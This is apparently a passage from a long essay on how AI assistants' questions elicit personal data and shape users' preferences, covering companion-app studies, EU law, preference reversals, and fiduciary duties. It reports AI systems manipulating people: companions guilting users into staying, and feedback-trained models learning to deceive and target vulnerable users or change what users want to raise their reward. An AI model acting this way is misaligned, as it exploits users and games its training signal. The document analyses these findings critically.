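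Discomfort is more informative than its absence. People complained about the direct and benefit-first chatbots, which were asking for information they didn't need. So complaints are a reason to look into an assistant's questions, but a lack of complaints doesn't show that the questions are acceptable.

The participants who felt comfortable didn't necessarily make a mistake. Many of the facts they shared were ordinary, the researchers kept the data on their university's own systems, and nobody measured any harm. The trial also covered only one conversation per person, and people may have trusted the chatbots because they trusted the researchers. The safest conclusion is that people's ratings were a poor guide to whether a chatbot was designed to collect their data.

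### Good listeners are empathetic too

One could reply that the reciprocal chatbots behaved like good listeners. A friend who hears about a honeymoon will ask how the couple met, and a good doctor responds to a patient's worry before asking about symptoms. Sayres and colleagues found that people with health concerns valued being asked for context. Warmth helps the user if it makes such questions easier to answer.

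This reply is right about warmth, since the chatbots that showed less of it collected more data. Making an assistant less sympathetic therefore wouldn't make its questions less intrusive.

A question is suspect if the user would stop answering on learning the real reason for it. A doctor can say "I'm asking about your sleep because it affects which drug I prescribe", and the patient will probably still answer. The chatbot in the trial could hardly have said "I'm asking how you met because I'm collecting facts about you". If the assistant asks where the couple met because they might enjoy going back there, it can tell them so.

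The same applies to what the assistant says about itself. A friend who says "I've been through that" about a divorce is usually telling the truth, but an assistant has had no such experience. A doctor who promises confidentiality has a legal duty to keep the promise, but an assistant can promise it only if its operator keeps the conversation private. A good listener also drops the subject when the other person doesn't want to discuss it, and continues to help.

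This test is more useful to developers and auditors than to users, who usually can't find out why an assistant asked something.

### Keeping people in the conversation

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, profit directly from longer conversations through subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps responded when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then sent a farewell.

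Five of the apps responded manipulatively to an average of 37.4% of the farewells, with rates ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. About a fifth of the manipulative replies pressed the user with questions. Others suggested that the user was leaving too soon, or implied that leaving would hurt the companion. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, never responded manipulatively.

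The researchers then had 1,161 adults talk to a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. The companion gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table compares the neutral reply with three of the manipulative ones.

| Reply to "goodbye" | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
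|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids them to leave | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |

The promise of "one more thing" kept people longest but didn't make them more likely to want to quit the app, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. Mild dark patterns on web pages also caused no backlash.

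De Freitas and colleagues found that curiosity explained the effect of "one more thing", while anger explained some of the extra messages after the manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In 75.4% of them, people repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 42.8% they responded politely, as they might to a person.

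In another experiment with 1,160 people, "one more thing" worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

An extra minute and a half is a small harm if it happens once. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes how it could grow through a loop in which spending time with a chatbot and relying on it emotionally reinforce each other. It also links heavy use to chatbots' limitless topics and human-like cues. Both papers deal largely with companions, so they don't establish that an assistant for booking hotels behaves this way, but an operator that measures success by time spent would have the same reason to make a booking assistant do it.

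### Noticing pressure and resisting it

If people can't rely on their own sense of comfort, a separate program could warn them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built one, a cartoon dog in the browser that watches a conversation and reacts when it detects manipulation. They tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an assistant. The assistant was scripted to flatter them, favour certain brands or claim human experiences, among other things.

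Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged one that contained a dark pattern. Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the recommendations the assistant was steering them towards. Warning them as the manipulation happened reduced this to 53.7%. When they also had to write a response, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no warning. Explaining the tricks beforehand did not significantly reduce it either.

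The successful warnings changed what people did without making them flag more messages, which is more evidence that noticing manipulation differs from resisting it. People flagged claims of human feelings or experiences more often than any other pattern, at 14.0%, yet still followed 73.3% of the recommendations that came with them.

Each group had about 30 people, so the percentages are rough, and some participants may have noticed manipulation without flagging it. The experiment also measured whether people followed advice, not whether they disclosed personal data. A warning such as "The assistant doesn't need your income to book this room" might work similarly, but the experiment didn't test one.

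### What the law forbids

In Europe, the GDPR is the main protection against pressure to disclose personal data. In its guidelines on social media, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) treats the GDPR's requirement of fair processing as the starting point for judging any deceptive design. Repeatedly asking users for data can also breach the rule against collecting more than necessary, and making them feel guilty can invalidate their consent. The guidelines mention voice interfaces only in passing, but the GDPR also applies to assistants. Regulators still have to show in each case that a design breaches the GDPR.

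Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It also lets the European Commission issue guidance on specific practices, including asking users again for a choice they have already made.

But Article 25 probably does little to limit an assistant's questions. It applies to online platforms, which the act defines as services that spread users' content to the public, and a private conversation with an assistant doesn't do that. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, as the EDPB points out, so most attempts to extract personal data would fall outside it even on a platform.

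The EU's AI Act applies to assistants directly. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban, with a similar threshold of harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

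An assistant that lies about needing a medical history is deceptive, but a regulator might struggle to show that a single instance is likely to cause significant harm. The regulator would have an easier case against an AI companion that uses guilt to keep a lonely teenager talking every night.

EU consumer law may cover some of what remains. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive practices that affect consumers' decisions, and the Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision. "One more thing" could therefore break consumer law even if the companion collects no new data and causes no serious harm.

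Luguri and Strahilevitz argue that many dark patterns already appear to violate US federal and state laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They also propose a numerical rule that courts could use to identify designs manipulative enough to be unlawful, based on the kind of comparison companies routinely make when they show different designs to different customers to see which sells more. For an assistant, this would mean comparing how many people state their income when asked once, neutrally, with how many do so when pressured.

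Since August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This makes it harder for a chatbot to pass as human, but it doesn't stop one from saying that it will miss the user. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, that they should take a break and that they aren't talking to a human. An earlier draft would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep companions from encouraging continued use with rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

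## When asking changes what the user wants

An assistant's question can change what the user wants, even if the question is polite and the assistant needs the answer and deletes it after the trip. Slovic argued that people often construct a preference while answering. If so, the wording of the question and the options offered can affect which preference they form.

### Two bets and two rankings

The classic evidence is the preference reversal, which Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein reported in 1971. They later repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers who played for their own money. This was one pair of bets:

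| Bet | Possible win | Possible loss | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 12 chips (11 chances in 12) | 24 chips (1 chance in 12) | 9 chips won |
| Long shot | 79 chips (2 chances in 12) | 5 chips (10 chances in 12) | 9 chips won |

When the gamblers chose between the safe bet and the long shot, they picked each about equally often. But when they named a selling price for each, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% wanted more money for the long shot.

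The gamblers' reversals went mostly one way, whereas occasional slips in reporting a single ranking would have produced reversals both ways. This is probably because naming a price makes people think about the amount they could win, while choosing makes them think about the odds. Similarly, a user asked about hotel rooms might choose a plain, quiet room over one with a river view, yet name a higher price for the room with the view. The assistant could then cite either answer as the user's preference.

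A constructed preference can still be useful. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which discusses the ratings that developers use to train language models, treats someone who picks one option in 75% of contexts as having a weak preference for it. By that standard, a traveller who picks the quiet room under three of four wordings of the question has given the assistant some reason to book it, though less than if they had picked it every time.

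Wording can also affect the choices people make through a chatbot. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make hypothetical choices through a chatbot, such as which of two colleges to work for. Some people read that they had offers from both, and others that they already worked at one. People were more likely to choose an option when the chatbot presented it as the existing arrangement. This preference may be partly sensible, since changing jobs takes effort. But an assistant could also present an option as the existing arrangement when there is nothing to change, by asking "Shall I keep the river suite, or switch to something cheaper?" before the user has booked anything.

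### Asking people what they intend to do

Questions can also change what people do. In 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked some residents of an American town to predict whether they would agree to collect money for a cancer charity. When the charity later called, about 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who hadn't made a prediction. In 1993, Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported that asking American households once whether they intended to buy a car raised the share that bought one by about a third. Among households that had said they were unlikely to buy, repeated asking lowered the share that bought one.

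Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. Later reviews suggest that it is usually much smaller than in Sherman's experiment. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood et al., 2016) combined 116 published tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person who had answered such a question would show more of the behaviour than a random person who hadn't about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding et al.) found an even smaller effect of 0.14 across 96 studies of health, and the result depended partly on each study's risk of bias.

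Wood and colleagues found little support for the usual explanations, such as that people act to stay consistent with what they said. The effect also doesn't prove that a question changed anyone's preferences. A household that already wanted a car might have bought one after the survey reminded them. Similarly, "Do you plan to eat out every night?" might lead a traveller to book more restaurants without making them any fonder of eating out.

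### Noticing, influence, steering and manipulation

Suppose a traveller has asked for a room "as cheap as possible" and is about to book one at €95. An assistant could affect that choice in several ways.

| | In the hotel example | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the user notice | "That room is over a bar that closes at 2 a.m." | The assistant adds something true and relevant, and the user decides how much it matters |
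| Influencing | The user takes a quieter room at €130 instead | The user's preference or choice differs from what it would have been without the assistant |
| Steering | The assistant asks "Wouldn't you love to wake up to the river?" because suites earn the operator more, and the user takes one | The influence serves an end the user did not set |
| Manipulating | "There's only one suite left", when there are twelve | The influence depends on misleading the user or exploiting a weakness |

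Helping someone notice something influences them only if it makes a difference. A heavy sleeper may hear about the bar and book the room anyway. To identify influence, we therefore need to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) define a system as influencing a person if the person's wants develop differently than they would have with a system that does nothing.

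Influence becomes steering when it serves the goals of someone other than the user. Suppose an assistant mentions the river view from a hotel's suites, which earn the operator more than other rooms. This isn't steering if the assistant would have mentioned the view because the user has said they love the water, even if suites earned the operator nothing extra.

Steering becomes manipulation when it bypasses the user's judgement. An assistant that says "This hotel would like you to consider a suite, which costs more" is steering openly, and the user can take that into account. Falsely claiming that only one suite is left is manipulation, because the claim works only if the user doesn't know the truth. An assistant can also manipulate without steering, for example by inventing a shortage of quiet rooms to hurry a user into taking the quiet room they asked for.

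Users often need help noticing what matters. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who can't say which width they want because they don't know that boots come in different widths. The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and every participant needed help with at least one. People could state a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

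That result shows that people can answer when given help, but not that they would stand by their answers later. The researchers counted a preference as formed if the person wrote anything. Their simulated shoppers can't show whether the assistant steers people's preferences either, because each shopper has a target item that fixes their preferences from the start. The assistant can make such a shopper aware of width, but it can't persuade them to want the wrong width.

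Real users can be persuaded to want something, and it is hard to tell afterwards that this has happened. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to mean a process in which prolonged interaction makes a system's own objectives part of what its users want. If an assistant has persuaded a traveller to want a river view, the traveller will be pleased with the suite and will say so if asked, so their satisfaction doesn't show that the assistant was serving them.

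### The argument that no question is neutral

One could defend an assistant accused of steering like this:

1. Every question draws attention to some things and away from others.
2. What people pay attention to affects what they want.
3. Every question therefore steers.
4. Nobody can be faulted for something unavoidable, so an assistant can't be faulted for steering.

Every question singles out one consideration, since an assistant has to ask about price, noise or the view first. Asking nothing doesn't solve the problem, because the assistant's guess then becomes the default.

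The claim about attention is only sometimes true. A traveller with a firm limit of €120 will probably still have it after a question about price. The question-behaviour effect is small on average, but the way of asking made a large difference to the gamblers in Las Vegas. So any question might influence somebody, but that doesn't mean every question influences everybody, or that all questions have equal influence.

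The argument fails at the next step because not all influence is steering. If a question about noise leads someone to choose a quieter room, it has influenced them, but it has steered them only if it served a goal they hadn't set. Even when an assistant can't avoid influencing its user, it can avoid putting the hotel's profits ahead of the user's interests.

The claim about fault is also too generous, because someone who can't avoid having an influence is still responsible for the part they can control. A waiter has to list the dishes in some order, and diners may favour whatever comes first. We wouldn't blame the waiter for that, but we would if the list always began with the fish the kitchen needed to use up.

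An assistant can control the direction of its influence. Suppose it offers 1,000 travellers a suite and a cheaper room, and 100 of them will take whichever it shows first. If it shuffles the order for each traveller, about 50 of those 100 will take the suite and 50 the cheaper room. If it always shows the suite first, all 100 will take the suite. Shuffling influences just as many people, but it doesn't push them all towards the more expensive room.

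The direction of a change matters for opinions as well as purchases. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares the influence of language models with that of Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens hear balanced information and discuss an issue before giving their views again. People in these polls also change their minds, so the comparison doesn't treat having no influence as the ideal.

An assistant can also be open about its influence. If it says "I'm showing suites first because this hotel is promoting them", the user can give that order less weight or ask for the cheapest rooms. But openness alone doesn't make steering harmless. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) cites an experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which a biased writing assistant changed people's attitudes on social issues. Most participants didn't notice the influence, and warnings did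 not reduce it.

It also matters whose aim the influence serves. A gap in the user's preferences gives the operator no right to fill it. A defender of the argument could reply that a user who has never thought about river views has no goal for the operator's aim to conflict with. This reply is strongest when the preference really doesn't exist yet. But people usually have broader goals, such as a pleasant trip that leaves money for dinners, and an assistant can judge the suite against those. If those goals don't settle the matter, the assistant can show both rooms with their prices.

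### How a system can learn to steer

A system can learn to steer its users without anyone intending it, if steering improves its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a program that recommends articles and scores points for predicting what people will click. It can score higher by making better predictions or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. The researchers call it *auto-induced distributional shift* when an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it receives in this way.

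For example, suppose 60% of travellers want the modest hotel and 40% the upmarket one. An assistant that always predicts "modest" is right 60% of the time. If it first talks to everyone about river views, and 90% then want the upmarket hotel, it can always predict "upmarket" and be right 90% of the time. Its uncertainty about each traveller has fallen from 0.97 bits to 0.47, though it has learned nothing about any of them. A designer who measured only the assistant's final uncertainty would conclude that its questions worked very well.

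Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of whether a program would exploit such an opportunity. The program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, both zero on average, and its penalty is the square of its error. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes predictable. The bad prediction adds a little over 0.25 to the average penalty, so it lowers the total penalty if the other number's variance is larger than that.

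Ordinary training, which reduced only the current error, produced programs that predicted zero. The researchers then added an outer layer of training, which ran many copies of the program in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. The scoring rule was the same, but the outer layer selected copies whose earlier bad predictions had improved their later scores. A developer who tries several versions of an assistant and keeps the one with the happiest users is doing something similar.

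In a simulated news service, the outer layer made recommendations more accurate but also changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers had built the simulation so that seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in the topic, so the result demonstrates the incentive but is weak evidence about real readers. They also tried moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

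A system that scores points for satisfying people has a similar incentive, because it can change what they want to something easier to provide. Carroll and colleagues analyse this by letting the reward for an action depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The total reward for a conversation is then

*U = Σ R_θ(s, a)*

where *s* is the situation and *a* the system's action at each step. The designer has to decide which θ does the judging. Suppose a traveller would at first rate the modest hotel 7 and the river suite 4, and that a long talk about romantic views would change these ratings to 5 and 9.

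| Who judges the booking | Modest hotel, no persuasion | Suite, after persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| The traveller as they were at the start | 7 | 4 |
| The traveller as they are at the end | 7 | 9 |

An assistant that learns from ratings given at the end of the conversation scores two more points by persuading the traveller. Carroll and colleagues argue that the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles this, because people judge an answer after reading it.

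Letting people judge each moment as it happens doesn't solve the problem either. In one of the paper's examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and the first one he sees earns the system −100. But it turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns +100. By the third, the system has more than recovered its loss. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where a person can change once and can't change back. If the changed person would give more reward on average in the long run than the unchanged person could, a system that plans far enough ahead will earn the most reward by changing them.

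Making an assistant plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but not all. It would still have a reason to use clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the loss of trust comes later. Judging the assistant's actions by the person's original wishes prevents the persuasion in the table, but it also ignores any good reasons the person has for changing their mind.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a system to act only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would judge the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out persuading the traveller to take the suite if they would otherwise have booked the modest hotel. But it could also rule out telling the traveller about the bar, because before hearing about it they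 wanted the cheapest room and would have rated the €130 one as worse.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found the same incentive in language models. Models trained on feedback from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial assistants.

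### Whether language models move people's views

The clearest effects on people come from models that researchers have told to push in one direction. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements shifted those judgements for two weeks. Neutral chats had no such effect, yet people found both kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing.

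A model can also shift people's preferences by emphasising certain values while keeping to the facts. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots that used the same accurate budget information. One framed the issue to favour cuts, one to favour increases, and one was neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the other two moved people's spending preferences in the intended directions. About a third of the original 514 participants did not complete the study, so the rest may not have been typical.

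Rahman and colleagues tested an assistant closer to one meant only to help. They asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in a city where their partner didn't want to live. Three quarters of the participants first talked the dilemma over with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers had instructed the models to act as a "thinking partner" and never to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The rest read a fixed, AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

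In a questionnaire right after the conversation, people gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model, and arose mainly because people placed more importance on success and status. They did not report a comparable fall in concern for others. The difference had nearly disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. People's opinions of the models did not predict how much their values changed.

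So a conversation can shift people's priorities even if nobody has told the model which way to steer them. This experiment doesn't show that it changes their decisions, because the researchers didn't score which side people's advice favoured. The conversations also took a few minutes longer than reading the text, and the extra thinking time may explain part of the shift.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, measured decisions about real money. People who entered a lottery for £97 decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. They decided after talking to ChatGPT, after talking to another participant, or without advice. The average donations were £25.80, £28.30 and £30.40, respectively, and none of the differences was statistically significant. People still found ChatGPT more convincing than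 the human advisers.

ChatGPT may have had little effect because it adapted to the person. When the researchers asked it directly how to divide the money, it gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, the amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' suggestions, and in 87% of cases it affirmed what the person planned to do. The results don't rule out a modest effect, as ChatGPT could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

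Longer use may shift preferences more than a single conversation does. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a trial in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned some of them to talk about personal matters. The paper reports that emotional support from an AI shifted preferences even in people who hadn't chosen it, including preferences about whether to discuss personal issues with an AI or a human.

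People also follow a model's suggestions in everyday use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed real conversations and classified 18.3% of turns as successful steering and 24.6% as failed attempts, so users followed about 43% of the attempts. Steering became more common over time. But the paper counts suggestions as steering even when they serve the user's own ends, so many may have been ordinary help.

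None of these experiments separates the effect of a model's questions from the effect of everything else it wrote. Zheng and colleagues came closer when they found that answering two questions made people more willing to accept faulty recommendations. Those people checked the recommendations less carefully, but what they wanted may not have changed.

### What a comparison of groups can miss

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared groups of people and found no sign that GPT-4's questions had shifted preferences. For each new case people judged at the end, the researchers compared the share of "yes" answers among those GPT-4 had questioned with the share among those who had written a paragraph instead. The shares were generally close.

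This result is reassuring about five minutes of questions from a model that isn't selling anything, but the comparison group had also spent time putting their preferences into words. If writing a paragraph and answering questions shape preferences in the same way, the two groups would look alike even though both had changed. The groups were also small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate shift.

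Comparing shares can also hide shifts in opposite directions. Suppose that 50 of 100 travellers care about having a river view, and the assistant asks all 100 about it. The question makes 20 of the others start to care, while 20 of those who cared decide that a view isn't worth the money. The total is still 50, so a comparison with 100 travellers who weren't asked would show no difference, even though the question changed 40 people's minds.

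In their experiment on defence spending, Wise and colleagues saw people move in opposite directions. A third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts hardened their original position, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases. The averages still moved as intended, but might not have with a different mix of participants.

A large effect on a few people can also barely change the average. If an assistant moves 2% of its users by 50 points on a 100-point scale and leaves everyone else alone, the average moves by one point. Williams and Carroll's models would produce this pattern, since they targeted the vulnerable 2%. In the donation experiment, two people who talked to ChatGPT cut their planned donations by £96 and £73, and one who talked to a human raised theirs by £72, but the group averages barely differed.

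Sometimes the spread of people's answers changes when the average doesn't. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the shift in average values had faded by the final task, but participants' sets of values had become less varied than those of people who had only read the text. Participants differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, though they hadn't come to favour the same ones. This reduction in spread was clear for ChatGPT and Gemini but not statistically significant for Claude.

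Researchers can detect individual changes by asking the same people before and after the conversation, but the earlier question may influence the later answer. Maier and colleagues asked people for a provisional donation before they received advice, and that figure strongly predicted the final one. These people may already have known what they wanted to give, or they may have decided when the researchers asked and then stuck to it whatever the adviser told them. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, warn that the questions researchers use to measure behaviour in medical trials can also change it.

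## What an assistant owes the person it questions

A doctor's questions can influence a patient, just as an assistant's can influence a traveller, and they are often far more personal. Within minutes of meeting someone, a doctor may ask how much they drink and whom they sleep with. A divorce lawyer asks about affairs and hidden bank accounts. Most people answer. This suggests an argument for letting assistants ask personal questions too:

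1. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers ask much more intimate questions than booking a hotel requires.
2. People accept this because professionals have duties of confidentiality, competence and loyalty, which restrict what they may do with the answers.
3. An assistant, or the companies behind it, could have the same duties.
4. Therefore duties should set the limit on an assistant's questions, and not how personal the questions are.

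### When an adviser has to ask

Financial advice is a useful test because the law requires firms to question their clients. Under an EU directive called MiFID II, an investment firm must find out about a client's knowledge, finances and aims before it recommends anything. This includes their income, property and regular financial commitments, and how large a loss they could bear. The firm is still responsible for this assessment if software gives the advice.

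Suppose a client has €30,000 in savings, owes €15,000 in tax next spring, and asks an adviser whether to put €20,000 into a share fund. If the adviser doesn't ask about her commitments and she invests, she will have €10,000 in cash when the tax bill arrives and will have to find another €5,000, perhaps by selling part of the fund at a loss.

The firm must also tell clients that it is asking so that it can act in their best interest. If a client won't provide the necessary information, the firm may not make a recommendation. Unlike the assistant that withheld a list of hotels until the user stated their age and job, the firm can't do its work without the answers. A client who simply tells the firm to buy ordinary listed shares doesn't have to answer these questions, because the firm isn't giving advice.

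People accept an adviser's questions partly because of the adviser's duties and partly because the advice depends on the answers. A dentist has a duty of confidentiality, but a patient who came for a filling would still object to questions about their divorce. An adviser's duties can make even a very personal question acceptable, but only if the question is necessary.

The third premise describes what could happen, but for now users have much weaker protection than a lawyer's clients do. When a client tells a lawyer something in order to get legal advice, legal privilege normally keeps it out of court. But in May 2025, a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI had to keep preserving new conversations until September.

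A duty of competence would rule out questions whose answers the assistant doesn't know how to use. A doctor who asks about chest pain knows what to do with the answer. If a booking assistant asks which medicines a user takes but can't tell which of them matter on a trip, it has collected health data without being able to help.

### Information fiduciaries

The duty of loyalty is the hardest to transfer to a company. Balkin, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known proposal for doing so in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argues that companies holding people's data should count as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone trusted to manage something valuable for another person, such as a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance. The companies would owe their users confidentiality, care and loyalty, and would have to make sure that anyone they shared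 the data with accepted the same duties. In *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018), Balkin applied the idea to social media companies, whose users are vulnerable to surveillance and manipulation.

*A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022) describes loyalty as an obligation to refrain from self-dealing, or using a position of trust for one's own benefit. A loyal company could still charge for its services. An assistant could loyally ask about a user's budget to find a suitable room, even if its operator earned a fee, but asking so that the operator could sell the answer to a lender would be disloyal.

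Pozen (2019), in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, introduced a critique he wrote with Lina Khan. They objected that the directors of an American company already owe loyalty to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by holding users' attention and selling ads, it can't put users first without giving up some of the shareholders' profits. Khan and Pozen also worried that the proposal would distract from stronger measures, such as reducing the largest companies' market power.

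Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* responds to the objection that a duty of loyalty to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders, and to a second objection that large technology companies are too self-interested to be loyal in practice. Investment firms offer some support for his answer to the first. They have shareholders too, but MiFID II requires them to act in their clients' best interests, so their directors have to pursue profit within that limit. The second objection is harder to answer, because a duty of loyalty doesn't make disloyalty less profitable. MiFID II partly addresses this by barring advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commissions from the companies whose products they recommend.

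Khan and Pozen's point about shareholders has less force against OpenAI and Anthropic than against an ordinary company. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. But only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, so a user whose income information has reached an insurer has no remedy under it. Most operators that deploy these companies' models are also ordinary businesses, so the point applies fully to them.

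### Loyal to whom?

An assistant may serve its user, its operator and its developer in the same conversation, whereas a doctor in private practice usually has only the patient to please.

Suppose an assistant asks, "What is the most you would pay per night?" The user hopes to spend €120 but truthfully answers €200. The best room available normally costs €130. An assistant that works only for the user would treat €200 as a ceiling and book the room at €130. A hotel chain's assistant could ask the same question and then offer the room at €195, so the honest answer would cost the user €65 a night. The question is equally personal in both cases, and the harm depends on whom the assistant serves. This supports the argument that depth is a poor limit, because even a shallow question can be harmful when the assistant isn't loyal to the person answering.

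Professionals deal with divided loyalty by avoiding it or disclosing it. A lawyer can't represent both sides in a lawsuit. A doctor who examines someone for an insurance company is expected to explain first that the insurer will see the report. A hotel chain's assistant has to serve both the chain and the user, so disclosure matters more. If it begins with "I work for the hotel chain and can only offer its rooms", the user may decide to give €120 as their budget.

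The developer complicates this further, because it may store the conversation and want to use it for training or advertising. Under Balkin's proposal, the duties attached to the data would bind both the developer and the operator. Those duties still wouldn't settle every disagreement between operator and user, because the operator has legitimate interests of its own. For example, a shop is allowed to recommend its own sofas. For now, developers resolve most of these conflicts through the rules they write for their models.

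### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which it rewrote on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values, and not only their instructions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, operators direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. (OpenAI calls operators "developers".)

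The section of OpenAI's Model Spec most relevant to asking is the new "Consider context carefully", which Cornelißen (2026) describes in detail in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. The model shouldn't use information about a user merely because it is available. It should weigh the benefit against the risk that the information is out of date, that the model has misunderstood it, or that the wrong people will see it. It should keep what the user said separate from what it inferred, and it shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. If ChatGPT had followed these rules, it probably wouldn't have stored "likes Nirvana" after a request for similar bands.

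When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should state its assumption or ask. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user before paying one whose bank details have changed.

OpenAI also adopts Nissenbaum's test of contextual integrity by name. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) recounts the example of a user who tells ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later asks it to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants, in a message that must not mention the pregnancy.

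*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on human agency in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". For example, the model may point out that the user could regret sending an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have made. That favours asking users over silently inferring what they want when the inference would change the result. Mowshowitz adds that the model should cover several readings of an ambiguous request if it can, and seek clarification as needed.

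OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a section called "No other objectives", in which OpenAI commits to optimising responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. A booking assistant that asked about someone's best-ever holiday just to keep them talking would fit poorly with that aim. But the commitment concerns OpenAI's own intentions, and a hotel chain running such an assistant has different ones. OpenAI also promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity, but this promise covers only its own products, such as ChatGPT.

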